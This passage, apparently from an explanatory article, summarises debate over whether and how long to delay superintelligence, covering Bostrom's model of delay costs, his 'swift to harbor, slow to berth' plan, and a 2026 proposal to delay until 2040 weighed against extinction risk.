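The longest delays are worthwhile when research moves at an intermediate speed. If it is very fast, a short wait removes most of the danger, and if it is very slow, people die while waiting and gain almost nothing. Caring less about the distant future usually favours a longer wait, because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life. But it can favour a shorter wait if life after superintelligence would be much better as well as longer.

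His basic model exaggerates the harm of a short delay. It gives everyone a 2.5% chance of dying each year, whatever their age. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number.

For many of the cases he considers, Bostrom recommends developing AGI quickly and then pausing briefly before putting it to full use, a plan he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The pause would let researchers study the actual system, but it would come when the developers are closest to winning, which is when Vinge had expected rivals to be most reckless. Bostrom himself warns that a badly organized pause could do more harm than good.

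Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026) describes Bostrom's paper as a striking change from the caution of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The paper differs less from his 2002 and 2003 papers, which had already given reasons to hurry.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). If it would otherwise arrive in 2028, about 740 million people, or 9% of those now alive, would die during the delay. For people now alive, the delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than nine percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible if the risk is as high as Yudkowsky thinks, but impossible if it is as low as More's multiplication suggests. The delay would also cause fewer than 740 million deaths, because superintelligence could not cure everyone immediately, and because medical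 research, including research with AI built for defined tasks, could continue in the meantime.
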